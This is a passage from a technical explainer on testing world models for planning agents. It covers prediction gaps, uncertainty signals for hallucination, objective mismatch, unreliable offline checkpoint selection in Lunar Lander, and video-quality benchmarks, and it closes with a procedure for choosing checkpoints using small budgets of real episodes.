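A tester should measure the gap between predicted and actual return both before and after optimisation. Suppose the model predicts a return of 420 for the starting policy, whose actual return is 400. After optimisation, the model predicts 700, but the actual return is 450. The gap has grown from 20 to 250, so most of the predicted improvement was false. The policy still improved by 50 points, which Yu and colleagues call its lift. Reporting the lift alongside the gap distinguishes a model that exaggerates real progress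 from one that makes the policy worse.

The gap would also help explain the results of retraining policies inside frozen models. If a new policy earns a high return in the model but a low one in the real game, it has probably exploited the model's errors. If it earns a low return in both, it failed to learn even the model's version of the game.

Yu and colleagues recommend testing four groups of policies: those that collected the training data, fixed policies of varying skill, policies that behave differently from the data, and policies optimised inside the model. The last group is the hardest test, as the Doom agent showed.

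### Does uncertainty rise where the model is wrong?

A planner could avoid some of these errors if the model gave a reliable warning. Hansen and Wang (2026) tested three possible warning signals in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*. They built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, and trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 of those tasks.

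| Signal | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Round-trip error | Decode a predicted latent into an image, encode that image, and measure how much the latent has changed |
| Instability | Measure how much the prediction changes during the later steps of noise removal |
| Disagreement | Repeat the prediction with different random noise and measure how much the results vary |

All three signals tend to be higher in fast-moving scenes, so Hansen and Wang divided them by the normal amount of movement in the task. They then compared the signals with the model's errors on about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, scoring each rollout by how much better it matched the real video than a persistence baseline did. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with this score, so higher uncertainty usually meant a worse rollout.

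This correlation is strong, but it combines data from 200 tasks. A signal could produce much of it by identifying which tasks are difficult, without identifying when the model is wrong within each task. A planner compares plans within one task, so it needs a signal that can identify those moments. The tester should also calculate the correlation separately for each task. The error score covers the whole image, so it can miss errors in small objects.

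Another weakness of disagreement is that, in random environments, a good model's predictions can disagree more than a bad model's. In the earlier bouncing ball example, a perfect model's predictions should disagree, while a model that always predicted the same side would show no disagreement despite being wrong half the time.

Hansen and Wang also used the round-trip error to decide what new data to collect. In ten unfamiliar tasks, they chose actions for which the model's predictions had a high round-trip error, collected 50 episodes per task and retrained the model. They then planned with the retrained model and scored the planner from 0 to 1.

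| Additional data | Improvement over persistence, in decibels | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 2.66 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen by round-trip error | 3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.89 | 0.362 |

Choosing actions by round-trip error led to better planning than choosing them at random, which suggests that this error helps identify gaps in the data that are useful to fill. Random actions made the predictions far more accurate but lowered the planning score, so more accurate predictions don't guarantee better planning. Each planning score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

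A planner also needs an estimate of how large an error to expect, which a rank correlation does not provide. Yu and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's value estimates are as accurate as its uncertainty implies. Suppose the model gives 100 plans a 90% chance of earning within 10 points of their predicted return. The model is well calibrated if about 90 of them do and overconfident if only 60 do.

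The tester should repeat this check on plans chosen by an optimiser. The results of random plans may fall within the stated range 90% of the time, but those of optimised plans only 60%, because the optimiser tends to select plans that the model overrates. The uncertainty estimate would then be reliable on average but too low for the plans the agent would carry out.

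## Choosing a checkpoint when only offline scores are available

Developers usually save a copy of a world model, called a checkpoint, every few passes through the training data, and then have to choose one for the agent to use. The most direct method is to run the agent with every checkpoint in the real environment, but on a robot that may be slow or dangerous. An easier method is to pick the checkpoint with the best offline score, which is computed from the model and logged data alone. This works only if checkpoints with better offline scores also tend to produce better control.

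### Objective mismatch

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) named the problem. A dynamics model is trained to make the recorded next states as likely as possible, while the planner that uses it tries to maximise reward, so progress on one objective need not help the other. For 1,000 trained models of cart-pole and 2,400 of Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the paper compared each model's one-step log-likelihood with its planner's average reward over ten trials.

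When the validation data were recordings of an expert, models with higher likelihood tended to earn more reward, though with a lot of scatter. The trend weakened as the data covered more situations, and it was no longer clear on data spread across the whole state space. Errors in states the planner never visits lower the likelihood on broad data but hardly affect the reward.

The mismatch also appeared within single training runs. In cart-pole, the reward earned with probabilistic models peaked and later fell, while their validation loss was still slowly improving after 500 epochs (passes through the data). The checkpoint with the lowest loss was therefore not the one that gave the highest reward.

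Lambert and colleagues then deliberately built a model that had a good likelihood but was bad for planning. They started with a cart-pole model that earned a reward of 176, close to the expert's 179 or more. They used an evolutionary search to lower the reward by adjusting only the network's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, with a large penalty if the validation likelihood dropped. The reward fell to 98 over five trials, and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions barely changed except around one time step, where a small error in the model had a large effect on control. Ordinary training does not search for such models, so the experiment shows that they exist but not how often they occur.

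The researchers also tried giving more weight in training to transitions near an expert's trajectory. This helped when cart-pole data were scarce, but it requires a good trajectory in advance. The experiments used small networks that received the true state, and they mainly tested likelihood, so they don't show whether a different offline score would predict control better.

### A lunar lander whose planner got worse

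Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, searched for such a score in Lunar Lander. Two people recorded 872 episodes (180,916 steps), including clean landings, near misses and crashes. The researchers trained a recurrent world model on most of these recordings for 500 epochs, saving 100 checkpoints, one every five epochs. The model resembles DreamerV3, with a memory of 256 numbers and a latent of 16, but takes eight state readings as input instead of an image.

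The planner replanned at every step with the cross-entropy method, using four rounds of 384 action sequences, each 25 steps long. Each checkpoint controlled the real game for 20 episodes. A return above 200 counted as a perfect landing.

Returns varied so much between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 80 to 120, that a 20-episode average could easily be off by 20 points or more. To reduce this noise, each checkpoint's return was averaged with those of its neighbours, seven checkpoints at a time. In the main run, the smoothed return peaked at +153.0 at epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving.

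The collapse happened in only some runs. With one random seed, a continuous run on an RTX 3080 graphics card peaked at +99.0 and averaged −31.9 over its last ten checkpoints. The same seed, data and settings on an RTX 5090 gave a peak of +168.0 and a final average of +157.6. In a separate set of eight runs, each with a different seed, five collapsed, but none collapsed when the same seeds were used on Reacher, the two-jointed arm.

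Validation loss did not distinguish the good runs from the bad ones. Among five runs compared late in training, the one with the worst loss had by far the best final return, +189.1. The error in predicted total reward over 25-step rollouts also kept falling during most collapses.

### The reward observability fraction

Smolyanskiy and Shock proposed a measure of whether future observations could correct the information that the reward head uses. Suppose the current latent is slightly wrong in some direction. The agent could in principle detect the error if it would change at least one of the next few observations. Otherwise, the agent cannot use those observations to correct it, and a reward head that depends on that direction may keep predicting the wrong reward.

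To compute the measure, they approximate the model near one latent by linear equations. The matrix A describes how a small change in the current latent changes the next one, and C describes how it changes the decoded observation. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAᴴ⁻¹ shows how the change would affect each of H observations, here 25. The directions that affect at least one of them form the observable subspace. Let r be the gradient of the predicted reward, which points in the direction where that reward rises fastest, and let P be the projection onto the observable subspace. The reward observability fraction is

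ROF = ‖P r‖² / ‖r‖²

The fraction is 1 if the gradient lies entirely in the observable subspace and 0 if the gradient is perpendicular to it. The paper proves that, in the linear approximation, the observations contain information about every direction in the subspace and add none about directions perpendicular to it. The subspace therefore has a clear meaning, but the fraction depends on the units in which the model stores its latents.

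For example, suppose a latent has two coordinates that do not affect each other. The observation depends on only one of them, while the predicted reward is their sum. The fraction is 0.5. If the model instead stores the observable coordinate at three times its value and divides by three wherever it uses it, every prediction stays the same, but the fraction drops to 0.1.

Versions 1 and 2 of the paper claimed that this fraction, and a composite score based on it, could predict how well a checkpoint would control the lander. They relied on a correlation of −0.71 with return across the checkpoints of one run. Version 3, from October 2026, withdraws the claim. Across further runs, the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79, and it was positive in some runs and negative in others among both healthy and collapsing runs.

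A fixed warning rule failed too. It flagged a run if the smoothed fraction fell more than 0.05 below its earlier maximum. The rule was set using 19 runs. On 12 new ones, it caught two collapses, missed six and raised one false alarm. Another experiment restricted the reward head to the 16-number latent, which new observations correct directly. The fraction rose, but the planner still collapsed, from a peak of +107.7 to a final average of +15.1.

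Rescaling the latents by their natural variation removes the dependence on units. The corrected fraction correlated positively with return in 20 of 22 Lunar Lander runs, but negatively in all eight Reacher runs. The researchers noticed this pattern afterwards and have not tested whether the corrected fraction predicts collapse, so it needs further work before it can be used as a score.

### How screening many scores produces a false winner

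The 100 checkpoints behind the original correlation are far from being 100 independent results, because neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network and so trace one smooth curve. Suppose the return rises until epoch 310 and then falls. Any score that happens to fall and then rise, turning near the same epoch, will have a correlation with the return close to −1. The same score will have a much weaker correlation in a run whose return keeps rising.

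The timing was misleading in a similar way. In the original run, the fraction turned about 60 epochs before the return, as an early warning should. In the other runs where Smolyanskiy and Shock could check the timing, it turned 90 to 155 epochs after the return.

Testing many scores makes it more likely that one will appear to track performance by chance. The researchers took 27 offline measures, including validation losses, rollout errors and properties of the linear approximation. They summarised each in four ways over a run: its average, its last value, its largest fall from an earlier peak and its overall trend. They compared the resulting 108 candidates with the final return and the size of the collapse in 17 runs. If every candidate were useless but each had a 5% chance of looking significant, about five would look significant.

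A permutation test accounts for this. It shuffles the outcomes among the runs, which breaks any real connection between the outcomes and the candidates, and records the largest of the 108 correlations. Repeating this many times shows how strong the best candidate's correlation tends to be by chance. Shuffling only the outcomes also preserves the similarities among the candidates, which matters because many of them measure nearly the same thing.

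None of the 108 candidates passed. The correlation needed to pass ranged from 0.755 to 0.882, presumably depending on the outcome and the set of runs. The best candidate, the trend in the error of predicted total reward, reached a correlation of 0.82, but on 12 new runs its correlations were −0.17 and −0.09.

These results don't rule out moderately useful scores, which would probably have failed because, with so few runs, only an excellent predictor could pass. The evidence also comes from only one task. Still, the best candidate failed on new runs, which is a good reason not to choose checkpoints by a correlation found in a single run.

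Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that offline scores may be unable to predict the collapse because they test only states from the logged data, or short rollouts from them. The planner, however, fails over hundreds of steps under its own actions. The researchers also examined how optimistic the planner's plans were and whether those plans strayed from the training data, but neither measure distinguished the healthy runs from the collapsing ones.

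### Errors that cannot change the plan

Prediction error is also a poor guide because it counts errors that do not affect the planner's choice, such as those that shift the scores of all plans equally. Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* At each test state, they took 128 plans (action sequences) from the planner's final round and ran each in the simulator. They then had each model choose from the same plans, so differences in search could not affect the comparison.

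LeWorldModel and DINO-WM were trained further on five tasks with three training recipes, in 18 combinations of model, task and recipe. On the states used for development, prediction error fell in all 18, but the chosen plans improved significantly in only seven. Error fell by 23% both for DINO-WM on the block-pushing task Push-T and for LeWorldModel on a task with a cube. This closed half the gap between DINO-WM's choices and those based on the true outcomes, but LeWorldModel's choices did not improve.

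The researchers isolate the errors that matter by shifting and stretching a model's predicted costs to fit the true costs as closely as possible. The cost of a plan here is the distance between its final latent and the goal. They call what remains the decision-relevant residual, and measure it as

DRR = √(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true costs across the plans available in one state. If ρ is zero or negative, the residual counts as 1. A correlation of 0.8 gives a residual of 0.6.

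Across the 18 combinations, the reduction in this residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in plans on separate test states. The correlation for ordinary prediction error was 0.61, so prediction error did contain some information about planning. The difference between the two correlations is uncertain because the 18 results come from only six pairs of model and task and are not independent. The larger practical limitation is that computing the residual requires running every plan in a simulator, which a tester with only logged data cannot do.

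Choosing better plans also did not always lead to more successes. With one recipe, DINO-WM closed 57% of the gap on the Push-T test states, but its success rate in full episodes went from 91% to 90%, a difference well within the noise. On average, it did finish closer to the goal. The success rate was already high, and replanning had probably corrected many of the original model's bad choices.

### Video quality and usefulness

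Choosing between different models raises the same problem, and for video models the easiest score to obtain is often image quality. The benchmark *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) tested 14 models on tasks for a two-armed robot. It averaged 16 measures of video quality into one score and compared that score with people's ratings and with the models' results in two practical uses.

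| Compared with the video score | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Human ratings of the videos | 0.825 |
| Success of policies trained on the generated data | 0.600 |
| Success when the model plans the actions | 0.360 |

The video score predicted human preferences much better than it predicted planning success. But the benchmark reports task results for only six models, and with six points a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. All six also planned badly, with average success rates between 10.5% and 20.5%, so there was little variation to predict. A separate network turned the generated video into actions, and its mistakes would also lower the success rate. The study therefore gives no good reason to choose a planner by video quality, but it cannot show that video quality and planning success are unrelated.

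*WorldArena 2.0* (Shang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) extended the benchmark to a second simulator and a real robot. It reports how well success in one setting predicts success in another, but gives no new correlation between video quality and usefulness. Among six models, the rank correlation was 0.771 between the two simulators, and 0.348 and 0.522 between each simulator and the real robot. None of these correlations was statistically significant. The success rates on the real robot are all multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten trials per task, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

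Scores for how well the videos obeyed physics were more consistent across the three settings, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 among 12 models. A video score can therefore rank models similarly across settings without predicting which model will succeed at a task.

In the new version, Shang and colleagues also trained policies inside seven world models. One policy initially rang a bell in 43.75% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 52.5–75.0% after training in the world models, or 87.3% after training in the simulator itself. The researchers attribute the smallest gains to poor video quality but did not test this separately. Very poor images may well prevent a policy from learning, even if small differences in image quality are a weak guide to a model's usefulness.

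*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2025) compared visual quality with a measure of how well a model follows actions. In its main test, an agent moves around a building to identify an object that is partly hidden or seen from a bad angle. The world model predicts what the agent would see after different movements. The agent succeeded in 50.3% of episodes without a world model, 58.3% with the video generator Wan 2.1, and 62.6% after the researchers adapted the generator using recordings of actions and their results.

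In one study, attractive video did not guarantee success, but models that followed actions more closely tended to do better. Action-following was measured by the perceptual similarity between predicted and real observations. This is close to the open-loop image error in earlier tests, so a score computed from recordings was informative here. That may be because the task mostly required predicting how a still scene looks from another position. On robot manipulation, where objects move on contact, the best adapted model raised success only from 44.5% to 46.5%.

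The number of predictions the agent requested also affected success. Increasing it from about 3 to 11 per episode raised one model's success rate from 53.4% to 61.0%, a larger change than most differences between models. Ranking models by success therefore requires giving each one the same planning budget.

The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that consistent rankings, accurate values and reliable decisions are more informative than pixel accuracy. Measuring any of these requires some record of what happens when an agent acts on the model's predictions.

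### Selecting with a small budget of real episodes

Most of this evidence concerns modest differences between models that have already learned a lot. Offline scores can still reveal gross faults and help explain failures. In Lunar Lander, the true reward for a logged crash was −100. The reward head predicted about −80 once the model had seen the crash, but only −7 to −10 when the model imagined it 25 steps ahead. This fault occurred in both healthy and collapsing runs, so it was useless for choosing between them, but it shows that the planner has little warning of crashes.

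The following procedure uses offline scores for what they do well and leaves the choice to real episodes.

1. Reject checkpoints with gross faults, such as predictions worse than persistence at the planning horizon or no response to actions. Do not reject one because its validation loss is slightly higher.
2. Keep checkpoints from throughout training, including early ones.
3. Run each in a few real episodes, with the same planner, settings and starting states. Drop the clear failures and give the rest more episodes.
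4. Test the winner on new episodes and report that result.
5. Repeat the training and selection with several random seeds, and report every run.

The budget in step 3 can be much smaller than the Lunar Lander study's. The full sweep in that study took 2,000 real episodes, more than twice as many as the training data contained. Testing every tenth checkpoint would have taken 200 episodes and would have included epoch 300, which was in the best period. Detecting a collapse takes even fewer. If returns have a standard deviation of 100, the difference between two five-episode averages has a standard error of about 63 points, so a fall of 180 points would usually be obvious. Telling two good checkpoints apart takes many more episodes.

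The new episodes in step 4 matter because the top scorer in any selection has probably had some luck. In the Lunar Lander study, one checkpoint averaged +173.5 over its 20 episodes, although the smoothed return around it stayed below +100. The researchers also trained policies inside the model and picked the best of 20 versions using 100 real episodes. The chosen version scored +217.5 on those episodes and +189.5 on 100 new ones.

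Several seeds are necessary because one run may be unrepresentative. If five out of eight runs collapse, as in the Lunar Lander panel, a developer who trains only once has a 37.5% chance of seeing no collapse and concluding that the method is stable. With three runs, the chance of seeing no collapse falls to about 5%. A collapsed run may still contain a good early checkpoint, so the developer should test for one before discarding the run.

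Combining models trained from different seeds can also help. Lu and colleagues found that choosing the best of three seeds on development states barely improved the plans. Averaging the three models' standardised scores for each plan, with a penalty for disagreement, beat a single model in 12 of 18 cases. On Push-T with LeWorldModel, it raised success in full episodes from 89.6% to 92.0%. The average gain over nine planned comparisons was only 0.5 percentage points, and each decision took three times as much compute. Averaging cannot remove an error that all three models share, so the combined planner needs the same test on real episodes.
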